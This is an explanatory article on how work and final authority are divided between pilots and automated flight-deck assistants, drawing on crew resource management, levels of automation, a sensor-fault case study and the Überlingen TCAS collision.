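# Dividing responsibilities between a pilot and an automated assistant in safety-critical decisions

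## The pilot, the assistant and the work they divide

An automated assistant on a flight deck is software that monitors the aircraft and its surroundings, warns the pilot of trouble and recommends a response. Some assistants also carry out actions. Unlike an autopilot, which performs a fixed task such as holding a heading or altitude when the pilot switches it on, an assistant takes part in decisions, so somebody has to settle which parts of a decision it should handle. Engineers use the term *function allocation* for the design decision that assigns each piece of work to a human or a machine.

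How to divide work between a pilot and an automated assistant has become a practical question because designers want aircraft to fly with fewer pilots. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, takes single-pilot operation as the typical case. On a long flight, one of two pilots sleeps while the other flies with help from "the box", which then has to behave more like a human copilot. Electric air taxis would fly low over dense cities with one pilot aboard or none. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, point out that a lone pilot may gain some advantages from advanced automation but still lacks the benefits of a second pilot.

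### A decision as a chain

Helping a pilot decide involves several jobs. A person or machine senses a condition, interprets it, proposes an action, chooses, carries out the choice and verifies the result. Suppose a passenger falls ill in cruise. A flight attendant reports the symptoms, and the pilot concludes that the flight must land early. The assistant proposes three airports, with the fuel and time each would take. The pilot picks one, the assistant loads the new route and the autopilot begins the turn. Somebody then has to check the heading and map to confirm that the aircraft is going to the right place.

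Each of these links can belong to the pilot, the assistant, both or neither. In the diversion, the proposal could easily belong to both, because the pilot may know more than the software about the hospitals near an airport. Shively, Lachter and colleagues use that case in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* and suggest a "scratch pad" on which the pilot would enter a plan and get back the predicted fuel use, arrival time and risk. The last link is the easiest to leave with neither, because the pilot may assume the software follows the turn when its developers assumed the pilot would.

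The division can also change with circumstances. Shively and colleagues describe *working agreements*, sets of goals, procedures and duties that pilots and designers can agree on before a flight. Under one such agreement, the automation follows a route on its own until it detects a possible hazard, after which it must ask the pilot before proceeding.

### Authority, responsibility and checking

*Authority* means being assigned to carry out a task or make a decision. An autopilot that is holding altitude has authority over the aircraft's climb and descent. *Responsibility* means answering for the outcome under law, regulation or an organisation's rules. If the autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude, the captain answers for it. Designers can transfer authority to a machine fairly freely, but responsibility is much harder to transfer. Shively and colleagues expect the human pilot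 to remain in command, and ultimately responsible for the team's performance, for the foreseeable future.

Neogi and colleagues use the term authority–responsibility mismatch for cases where one agent carries out a task and another answers for its outcome. Their example is a proposed hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Earlier studies had found such aircraft hard to control as lift shifts from the wings to the rotors, and an automatic mode could manage the change. It might engage by itself below a certain ground speed, or command the rate at which the aircraft slows. The automation would then have authority over the deceleration while the pilot still answered for the landing, so the pilot would have the added task of monitoring the automation.

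*Monitoring* means observing a condition, or another agent's work, to notice when intervention is needed. *Cross-checking* is stricter because it requires two agents to verify the same condition or action independently. Shively and colleagues mention a crew in which one pilot hears the controller clear the aircraft to descend to flight level 270, roughly 27,000 feet, and the other hears 260. If each pilot says what he or she heard, they will notice the discrepancy. If the second pilot merely repeats the first one's figure, the crew has not cross-checked the clearance.

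The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) says that monitoring and cross-checking may be the last line of defence against an accident. It also describes how a seemingly harmless rule can weaken them. One operator required an announcement to the passengers whenever the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. New radio frequencies and altitude clearances tend to arrive at about that height, so the announcement distracted one pilot when both needed to be listening, and the operator dropped the rule.

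A *gap* is a safety-critical condition that neither the pilot nor the assistant checks. It need not come from carelessness. Suppose the pilot's checklist omits cabin pressure because its writers believed the assistant monitored it, while the assistant's designers left it out because they believed it was on the checklist. The pilot and the assistant can then do everything asked of them on every flight while neither monitors cabin pressure. Neogi and colleagues observe that missed monitoring usually goes unnoticed as long as everything is going well.

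### How two pilots divide a flight

Airline crews had to divide this work long before software could make recommendations. At any moment, one pilot is the *pilot flying*, who controls the aircraft's path, and the other is the *pilot monitoring*, who watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path and intervenes if necessary. Crews used to call the second role "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003), the forerunner of the 2017 guidance, objected that this name "misses the point", because accident data, studies of crews and pilots' own experience all showed how much depended on that pilot's monitoring.

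The 2017 guidance strictly separates the roles. The pilot flying stays engaged in flying even when the autopilot is controlling the aircraft, and hands over the aircraft before turning to anything distracting. A handover requires a spoken assignment, a spoken acceptance and a short briefing on the state of the aircraft, so that exactly one pilot is always flying. The FAA spelled this out because its review of operators' manuals found that they did not always define the two roles clearly.

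Intervention follows a script too. If the aircraft is slightly above the proper descent path, the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", referring to the marks on the instrument, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and does so. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two successive challenges, the operator's procedures may direct the pilot monitoring to announce "I have control, going around", take over and break off the landing. The pilot flying also checks the pilot monitoring's work. In some operations, the pilot flying steers by hand while the pilot monitoring enters the settings that guide the steering. If the pilot flying sees that the approach mode is not armed, they say so and ask the pilot monitoring to arm it.

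The FAA also asks the monitoring pilot to remember that the displays may be wrong and to look for other evidence that confirms or contradicts them. An assistant that compares sensors does a similar job.

Command is separate from the flying and monitoring roles. A captain can hand the flying to the first officer and take over the monitoring while remaining the pilot in command. Human crews therefore already have a mismatch between authority and responsibility, and procedures for managing it.

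### What crew resource management teaches

Procedures for the aircraft do not help much if the two people following them cannot work together. *Crew resource management* trains them to do so. The US military had team training for flight crews in the 1950s, and in the 1970s Pan American World Airways started "crew concept training" after a series of pilot-error accidents in the Pacific. United Airlines and KLM began programmes at about the same time, and in 1979 NASA and the airlines held a workshop on the subject, according to a history published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1995). Shively and colleagues name two accidents that showed the need for this training. United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel, and Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 crashed after a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted its crew.

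Much of the training concerns speaking up. The FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004) says instructors should look for crew members who state what they know and persist until there is "some clear resolution", question each other's decisions, and acknowledge that they have understood a decision once it is made. It also recommends balancing assertiveness with respect for authority, which is hard to do. The Flight Safety Foundation reported on a 2009 crash in which the captain continued an approach while both pilots struggled with asymmetric flaps, and the first officer did not press him on the decision. US accident investigators then asked for exercises to teach first officers to voice concerns assertively and captains to lead in a way that lets them.

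Acknowledgement matters because a message has no effect unless someone takes it in. In one model that instructors use, communication is complete only when the sender has transmitted the message, the other person has received it and the sender has received feedback. A related routine, "verbalize, verify, monitor", applies this to actions. A pilot about to change an autopilot mode says so, the colleague confirms that the change fits the plan, and both check that the aircraft responds as they expected. With this last step, the routine covers the end of the decision chain as well as the middle.

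The pilot in command still makes the final decision after listening to the information and alternatives that everyone contributes.

The FAA reports that attitudes to teamwork improve after a first training course and slip back without reinforcement. Crews who practise regularly also perform better in both simulated and real airline flights. These findings measure attitudes and crew performance, and do not by themselves show how many accidents the training prevents.

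### Why assistants borrowed the pattern

Shively and colleagues think that automation research now faces the problem airlines faced forty years earlier: how to make full use of every member of a team. Older automation had little to contribute to a discussion, but software that can suggest a course of action or detect that a pilot has fallen behind needs a way to communicate this to the pilot.

Crew resource management also suited engineers because it had come to focus on behaviour that an instructor can observe. Early courses borrowed from business-school seminars and assessed pilots' personalities, which pilots disliked and which gave nobody much to act on, but the emphasis shifted over two decades. Rather than requiring software to have a cooperative attitude, which would make little sense, engineers can require it to wait for an acknowledgement and test whether it does. Matessa, in *Using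 a Crew Resource Management Framework to Develop Human-Autonomy Teaming Measures*, therefore starts from a scheme that grades pilots' teamwork using markers of good and poor performance, and asks how the same kind of measure could apply to a machine.

The pattern fits a pilot and an automated assistant imperfectly. It was meant partly to help subordinates who were afraid to contradict a captain, and software doesn't have that fear. An assistant may still fail to get the pilot's attention, and Shively and colleagues ask what it could use in place of a touch on the shoulder. Two human pilots also have much the same senses and instruments, whereas an assistant takes in sensor data in more detail than any person could follow, and the pilot can look out of the window and understand what other people want. Neogi and colleagues treat research on human teams as part of the foundation, but quote a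 warning that it will not transfer one-to-one.

### The sensor that stopped agreeing

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) applied the pattern to an imagined passenger flight into a city. They simulated the flight with a model of the AW609, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. One human pilot was in command, and an assistant acted as copilot.

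The aircraft has three ways of finding its position. GPS uses satellite signals. Lidar measures distances to the surroundings with laser pulses. An inertial measurement unit senses acceleration and rotation, which a computer can use to work out how far the aircraft has moved. As the aircraft descends among tall buildings, the walls interfere with the satellite signals and the GPS position becomes less accurate.

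The assistant detects this by comparing the positions from the three sensors. It treats a sensor as reliable if its position is close enough, horizontally and vertically, to the position from at least one other sensor. The permitted distance depends on the aircraft's height above the ground. Lidar and the inertial unit still agree, but GPS agrees with neither, so the assistant marks GPS as unreliable, works out the position from the other two, warns the pilot and recommends another sensor.

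*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the display, in which the pilot sees a map with a separate marker for each sensor. A warning icon appears beside a bar that shows how serious the error is. The display gives the size of the disagreement in terms a person can grasp at once: within a building, within a block, or across town.

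If the pilot agrees that GPS has become unreliable, and another reliable sensor is available, the assistant switches to the recommended sensor. If the pilot disagrees, GPS stays in use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues followed crew resource management in having the assistant wait for an acknowledgement and in giving the pilot in command final authority. They later wrote the exchange as formal contracts precise enough for software to check.

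In a companion story, the pilot is the first to see that a damaged vehicle is blocking the landing pad. The pilot calls off the landing, the assistant calculates routes to other sites and presents the best one with its reasons, and the pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives. The assistant detected the problem in the first story, but the pilot makes the choice in both.

The pilot's right to disagree about the sensor matters because comparing sensors can identify the wrong one as faulty. Agreement between two sensors is good evidence that both are right, but two sensors that shared an error would also agree, and would make an accurate third one look faulty. Ganeriwala and colleagues presume in their scenario that Lidar and the inertial unit are the better sources, but acknowledge that these can err too. A pilot who recognises a tower outside the window may have evidence that none of the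 three sensors supplies.

Suppose the pilot agrees, and the assistant switches from GPS to Lidar. The warning and the pilot's answer were both about GPS. The pilot may take the recommendation as a sign that the assistant has already tested the Lidar, while the assistant's designers may have counted on the pilot's agreement as the last check before the switch. In that case, the Lidar may go unchecked.

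## Methods for deciding who does what

Bhattacharyya and colleagues concluded from building their sensor assistant that designers should finish allocating tasks before anyone writes the software. They had first left the comparison of sensor errors to a supporting program outside the assistant, and had to rearrange the work when they tried to verify the design. Engineers have had methods for allocating tasks since 1951. The methods differ mainly in where the designer starts, which determines much of the resulting allocation.

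### Comparing people with machines

The oldest method came from American plans for a new air traffic control system. The Air Navigation Development Board paid ten psychologists to set out the research the project would need. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared what people do well with what machines of the day did well. Engineers now call the result the Fitts list.

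| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
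| Exercising judgement | |

A designer using the list breaks the work into tasks, decides whether a person or a machine does each one better, and assigns it accordingly. Schutte, Goodrich and Williams call this substitution-based allocation in *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*.

Fitts and colleagues were more cautious than this procedure suggests. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and that cost, training and fading skills also mattered. They doubted that people could watch reliable equipment for hours and then take over in an emergency, because a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot suddenly understand it. They proposed that machines generally monitor people instead. Railways already worked this way, with staff keeping the trains moving while automatic equipment guarded against collisions.

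The Fitts list persisted through sixty years of criticism, even though Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list". In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) think its simplicity is one of the main reasons. They defend it as a theory that explains which tasks engineers have already automated, rather than as a guide to designing new systems.

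The list of tasks that people do better has also shrunk. By 2011, according to de Winter and Dodou, computers sometimes beat people at chess, lip-reading and face recognition, and machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning. Software has become much more capable since then.

### Automating whatever a machine can do

A designer can automate everything the technology allows, without first comparing the pilot with the machine, and leave the remaining tasks to the pilot. Schutte and colleagues call this machine-based allocation. They object that the remaining tasks are usually very difficult and may have little to do with one another.

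The pilot may also wait a long time for one of these tasks. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) said that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

The Fitts list can also lead to replacing people with machines. De Winter and Dodou recount Jordan's 1963 argument that if we describe people in terms that make them comparable to machines, we can always replace them with machines. Fitts had also written that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, engineers should be able to build a device that performs it at least as well. De Winter and Dodou answer that the abilities the list assigns to people are exactly those that nobody can describe mechanically. That answer was stronger in 1951 than it is now, because machine learning lets engineers automate a task without first describing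 how people do it.

### Choosing a level, or several

Both of these methods tend to treat a task as belonging wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, whose operators shared the work with a computer. They described the possibilities as a scale of ten levels, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, set out roughly as follows:

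1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
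10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The designer chooses a level of automation for each decision. The sensor assistant works at level 5, because it changes sensors only if the pilot agrees. At level 6, it would change them unless the pilot objected, so a pilot who did not answer would keep GPS at level 5 but get Lidar at level 6. The difference matters because pilots sometimes fail to respond, a case that Ganeriwala and colleagues added to the later model of the assistant.

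A single automation level for the whole system may not show which parts of the work the assistant does. For example, an assistant might compare all the sensors but leave the pilot to choose between them. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the action. The designer chooses a level of automation for each stage, and can then adjust the levels after seeing how they affect performance, workload and the operator's awareness of the situation. The sensor assistant would rate high on acquiring and analysing information, in the middle on deciding, and high on carrying out the action once the pilot has agreed.

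### Starting from the reason for having a pilot

Schutte and colleagues at NASA begin by asking why there must be a human on the flight deck. They answer that the pilot makes the high-level decisions, manages risk, and steps in when the automation fails or something unforeseen happens. The designer then allocates tasks to keep the pilot fit for that job, so the pilot is given some tasks even though automation could do parts of them better.

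In one example of dividing responsibilities, a car follows a motorway by itself, but the driver has to take the wheel to leave one motorway and join another. If the driver misses the exit, the car stays on the motorway and its warnings grow louder. Handling the junctions keeps the driver involved in the journey and exercises driving skills more than steering along a straight road would.

In one proposed flight deck, the automation can fly a stretch of the route, but the pilot has to intervene at critical points, and the stick and throttle are the only means of commanding the aircraft. If the aircraft approaches a stall or another aircraft, the software pushes back on the stick, but the pilot can overpower it. If the pilot stops responding, the automation sends an emergency signal and plans an automatic landing at the nearest acceptable airport.

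This design asks pilots to do some tasks by hand on every flight, even though an autopilot would do them more precisely. The practice should better prepare pilots for the rare flight when they need those skills. Whether the design is worthwhile depends on how often a well-prepared pilot rescues a flight and how often the extra manual flying goes wrong.

### Designing for what each needs from the other

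Some researchers think designers should not begin by dividing up the tasks. In 2002, Dekker and Woods urged developers to abandon the "who does what" question and make automated systems into good team players. A designer who follows this advice starts with an activity that the pilot and the assistant share, looks for the points where one depends on the other, and uses them to set requirements for what each must show and tell the other.

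*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) turns this approach into fourteen rules of thumb, starting from a review of 120 articles. The rules cover noticing events, making sense of them, adapting, seeing a situation from another perspective, and coordinating. An evaluator uses the technology normally, scores it on each rule from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), and writes down the reasons. One rule is to show current data beside past and expected values. For example, a display showing GPS drifting away from the other two sensors over the past minute could be more useful to a pilot than a message that says only "GPS unreliable".

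Eight practitioners tried an early version of the rules and thirteen tried a later one, and the researchers revised the rules after each trial. These trials are evidence that designers can use the rules, but not that teams perform better with the resulting designs.

Pairing a person with a machine does not guarantee better decisions. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did no better, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Gains appeared more in creating content than in making decisions.

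### The methods applied to the sensor

Each of these methods would lead a designer to build a different assistant for the flight among the tall buildings.

| Method | Who judges that GPS is unreliable | Who makes the switch | Who checks the Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitts list | Assistant compares positions, pilot exercises judgement | Assistant | Assistant, if the designer listed this as a task |
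| Leftover | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant, with the pilot left to cope when no sensors agree |
| Level 5 | Assistant recommends, pilot approves | Assistant | Not specified |
| Role-based | Pilot, after a warning | Pilot | Assistant, with the pilot practised enough to navigate if it is wrong |
| Interdependence | Both, by sharing evidence | Either | Both |

The leftover and role-based designs differ most. A leftover designer would let the software change sensors without asking the pilot, because it can already work out which sensors agree. The pilot would hear about the problem only when all three sensors disagreed, low over a city, after many flights in which the software had handled everything. A role-based designer would consider that moment first, and might have the pilot make the switch by hand or compare the aircraft's position with a landmark before each descent, even though the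 software is better at comparing numbers.

The interdependence design comes closest to making somebody check the Lidar. Its designer would ask what the pilot needs in order to answer the warning sensibly, which includes knowing how well the proposed replacement agrees with the other sensors. The assistant also needs the pilot to report what is visible through the window. The Fitts list would also produce a check, but only if the designer had listed it as a task, because none of the methods can allocate a task that nobody has identified.

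### Objections and replies

Dekker and Woods dispute the assumption that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work. Once an assistant compares the sensors, the pilot no longer has to, but has the new task of deciding whether to believe its warnings. De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 report had foreseen much of this, including the loss of manual skill in pilots who rely too much on the autopilot. They also cite Lintern's point that people who refuse to discuss which functions to automate cannot expect engineers to take them seriously.

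The designer must divide tasks between the pilot and the assistant, but doing so creates new tasks, so the designer has to list the tasks again. Simulating a proposed allocation is one way to find the new tasks.

A more specific weakness of the ten levels is that they do not define who checks what. An assistant can work at level 5 whether or not it tests the Lidar before recommending it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discovered that their own assistant recommended a replacement without checking that the replacement was reliable, although their written requirements called for the check. Dividing the work into four stages would not have exposed the omission, because the stages end when somebody carries out the action, and verifying the result comes later.

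Gao and colleagues describe a different criticism from Shneiderman, that the scale implies more automation must mean less human control. He would rather rate the two separately. An aircraft that resists a stall but lets the pilot overpower that resistance could then score high on both.

The methods also need information that designers seldom have. To assign a task to a person or a machine, whichever does it better, a designer must know how well each does it under the conditions of the new system. Fitts and colleagues called for research to supply such data. In 1985 Price concluded that the data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, think that events have proved him right.

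Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, a professor of human factors engineering who had defended levels of automation. By their account, Kaber accepts that experiments on the levels have given inconsistent results, but he still finds the levels useful, wants researchers to define them more finely, and thinks designers should keep them until there is something better. They ask how useful a model can be if it predicts poorly, particularly in the design of safety-critical systems. They suspect that the concept itself is flawed, in which case finer levels would not help.

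Jamieson and Skraaning drew on Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Only four of those experiments had any participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added one of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full simulator. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance on the main task in routine conditions was +1 in a study of airline pilots, −0.82 in a study of military personnel, and zero in the other three, although the nuclear operators' awareness of the situation rose with automation.

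There are only five studies, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method, which they borrowed from the meta-analysis. Still, the results show that a designer who picks a level of automation for an airliner or a power plant has little basis for predicting how it will affect performance. The degree of automation may still make a difference to skilled operators, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may predict results in simple settings.

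Kaber also pointed out that the car industry's standards body had adopted levels for automated driving, and Europe's aviation regulator now has levels for AI. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that an FAA working group found several airlines had begun with rigid levels of automation in their operating policies and later dropped them. Pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, and these did not fit on a single scale. The levels are still convenient names for broad types of arrangement, as long as they are not treated as specifications.

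### Letting the division change

Designers can let tasks move between the person and the computer during operation, often because the person has become too busy or has time to spare. This is called *dynamic allocation*. De Winter and Dodou quote Rouse, who asked in 1994 why a task that either a person or a computer could do acceptably should be assigned strictly to one of them.

In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) derive a precise rule for dividing a batch of radar contacts between an automated system and a human operator. The system classifies some contacts as hostile or not hostile and refers the rest to the operator, who becomes less accurate as the number of referrals grows. The rule determines how many contacts to refer and which ones.

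For each contact, the automation estimates the probability *p* that it is hostile. In the researchers' experiment with people, a false alarm cost 8 points and a missed hostile contact cost 12. If the automation classifies the contact itself, it chooses the label with the lower expected cost:

A(p) = the smaller of 12p and 8(1 − p)

Suppose instead that it refers the contact to an operator who has *w* contacts to classify. The expected cost is then

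H(p, w) = 8(1 − p) × f(w) + 12p × (1 − t(w))

Here f(w) is the share of harmless contacts that the operator wrongly calls hostile, and t(w) is the share of hostile contacts that the operator catches. The general version of the rule can add a charge for each referral, which was zero in the experiment. The *referral index* is the expected saving from asking the operator:

R(p, w) = A(p) − H(p, w)

For each possible workload *w*, the automation ranks the contacts by this index and adds up the savings from the top *w*. It then picks the workload with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues proved that this method minimises the expected cost under their assumptions.

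An operator who followed the experiment's instructions perfectly would catch 87% of hostile contacts and wrongly flag 4.6% of harmless ones. For a contact with a 40% chance of being hostile, the expected loss is 4.8 points if the automation decides and 0.84 if the operator does, so the rule refers the contact to the operator and saves about 4 points. For a contact with a 95% chance, the expected loss is 0.4 points for the automation and 1.5 for the operator, so the automation should keep it. If the operator has 15 contacts but time for only 10, and the other five get random answers, referring the 40% contact saves only about 2.6 points.

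Kaza and colleagues first tested the rule in simulations of 25 sets of conditions, with 2,000 batches of 20 contacts for each. They compared it with a "blind" policy, which always referred the same number of contacts, picked at random. The rule's cost was at least 15% lower in every set of conditions. But the rule did hardly any better than a policy that fixed the number of referrals and used the index to choose them. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right contacts rather than from varying the operator's workload. The researchers note that the best workload varied little in these simulations, and that the rule's advantage over the fixed-number policy could be larger where it varies more.

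The researchers then ran two experiments with people. In the first, participants classified 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts in two-minute rounds, and the researchers used the results to estimate f(w) and t(w). In the second, 14 other participants worked through contacts that the two policies had selected from the same 12 batches. The blind policy referred 84 contacts in all and the new rule between 70 and 100, so the amount of human work was roughly the same. The team's decisions had a lower average cost under the new rule, and a difference this consistent would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 10⁻¹²).

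This partly answers Price, since researchers can measure the performance data they need for a narrow task that people repeat many times. But the estimates came from 18 of the 28 people in the first experiment, because the researchers excluded anyone who finished less than 55% of the contacts. That may have removed some of the people most affected by a heavy workload. Participants could also rest between rounds, which a pilot on approach cannot do.

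The rule would need changes before it could handle the sensor warning. It treats the cases in a batch as independent, but successive GPS errors on the same street have the same cause. It also assumes that the operator's answer is final and that the operator answers without seeing the automation's assessment, whereas the pilot in the sensor example sees the assistant's assessment and may think it is wrong.

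## Who prevails when pilot and assistant disagree

In Kaza and colleagues' radar experiment, whoever classified a contact made the final decision about it. On a flight deck, the pilot and the assistant may reach different answers, and the aircraft can follow only one. Dividing the tasks does not determine which one it follows, so designers, and sometimes regulators, need a separate rule for the final decision.

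### Five rules for the final decision

The possibilities fall into five broad types:

1. *Inform*: the assistant warns or recommends, and the pilot does the rest.
2. *Consent*: the assistant acts only if the pilot agrees.
3. *Objection*: the assistant acts unless the pilot objects within a set time.
4. *Override*: the assistant acts at once, and the pilot can stop or reverse it.
5. *Limit*: the assistant enforces a boundary that the pilot cannot pass.

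Consent and objection are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A limit has no obvious place on the scale, because the pilot is free to do anything within it.

The table below uses the sensor assistant to show how the rules differ. It covers a pilot who mistakenly chooses to keep a faulty GPS and an assistant that mistakenly selects a faulty Lidar to replace a good GPS. Under the limit rule, the assistant locks out any sensor that fails its comparison.

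| Rule | Pilot is wrong | Assistant is wrong | Pilot is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | GPS stays in use | Harm only if the pilot believes the warning and switches | GPS stays in use |
| Consent | GPS stays in use | Harm only if the pilot agrees | GPS stays in use |
| Objection | GPS stays in use | Lidar takes over unless the pilot objects in time | Lidar takes over |
| Override | GPS returns after a spell on Lidar | Aircraft uses Lidar until the pilot notices and reverses the switch | Lidar takes over |
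| Limit | Lidar takes over | Lidar takes over, and the pilot cannot get GPS back | Lidar takes over |

Only the limit protects the flight from a pilot who insists on the wrong sensor, but it also prevents the pilot from correcting the assistant when the assistant is wrong. The later version of the sensor assistant combines consent with objection by asking the pilot first and taking over if there is no reply within five seconds.

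Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use forceful interventions sparingly. They rank technology by assertiveness, from displaying information through recommending and interrupting to taking control, and warn that an assertive but misleading intervention can make a person perform much worse. Aircraft designers have still used the more forceful rules where pilots had little time or might be unable to respond.

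### Überlingen and the duty to obey

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how long each will take to reach its closest point to the airliner. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew when that time falls below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, a command such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

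Basic TCAS follows the inform rule because the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. In 2002, nobody had settled clearly enough what a pilot should do if a controller ordered the opposite manoeuvre.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole area from two workstations. The visual conflict alert was out of service and the telephones were not working. He noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

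The Boeing's captain obeyed TCAS. The controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, but a copilot with no assigned duties on the flight objected that TCAS was commanding a climb, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The commander answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller repeated his instruction, and five seconds before impact the copilot said again, "It says 'climb'". Both aircraft were descending when they collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

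Each crew was following its own airline's procedures. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator had based its manual on FAA guidance, which put the TCAS advisory first. In its guide for pilots, the manufacturer of TCAS had called it a "backup" to air traffic control but also stressed that pilots must follow it even when it contradicted a controller's instruction. Either ranking could have worked if both crews had used it. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, listed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes.

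In January 2001, a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS commanded a climb, while the other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had commanded. The crews saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS advisories whatever the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets international aviation standards, strengthened its procedures from November 2003. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which contains the present European wording, requires pilots to respond immediately, to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The only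 exception is when following the advisory would jeopardise the aircraft. For instance, under ICAO's procedures, stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS.

The regulators changed who prevails without changing what the equipment could do. TCAS still only informed the pilot, but the pilot was no longer free to choose whether to obey it.

The case for obeying the assistant depends on what the pilot can know. In the sensor example, a pilot who recognises a tower outside has evidence the assistant lacks. In a possible collision, the view from the window is less reliable, because the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, particularly at night. The pilot also cannot see what TCAS has commanded in the other cockpit, so a manoeuvre that looks sensible from one aircraft can cancel out the other's escape. EASA, the European regulator, warned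 in a safety bulletin that some manuals could lead crews to think they could disregard an advisory because of what they saw.

### Giving the manoeuvre to the autopilot

Pilots who are required to obey an advisory do not necessarily do so. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They judged compliance in two ways. One compared the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed threshold, and the other allowed for the pilot's reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft should change its vertical speed.

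The allowance matters because a pilot who does everything as expected can still be just short of the required vertical speed at the eight-second check. If TCAS commands a descent from level flight, the pilot has five seconds to react, and the aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute at the expected acceleration of a quarter of gravity.

Overall compliance after eight seconds was 38% by the fixed threshold and 55% by the more lenient method. After 12 seconds, both methods gave about 54–55%. For commands to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 33% by either method. Many of the failures were mild. The lenient method classed about 40% of responses to these commands as weak (in the right direction but too slow) and only about 5% as opposite. The study did not cover why pilots failed to comply, and radar measures vertical speed less accurately than an aircraft's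 own recorders. Even so, pilots often did not comply fully, although the rules already determined what they should do.

Airbus responded by letting the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) explains that this avoids excessive or incorrect reactions by the crew, who monitor the manoeuvre. On aircraft with this function, the autopilot follows the command if it is already on, and the pilot can override it at any time by disconnecting it and flying by hand. If the crew does nothing, the autopilot now carries out the avoidance manoeuvre, whereas with the basic system the aircraft stays on a collision course.

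Pilots seem to accept the arrangement. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that, in an analysis of more than 130,000 flights, A350 and A380 crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. The figure measures willingness to use the function, not how many manoeuvres it improved. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, had set out its conditions in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), including a warning before the aircraft changes its path by itself and the ability to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre.

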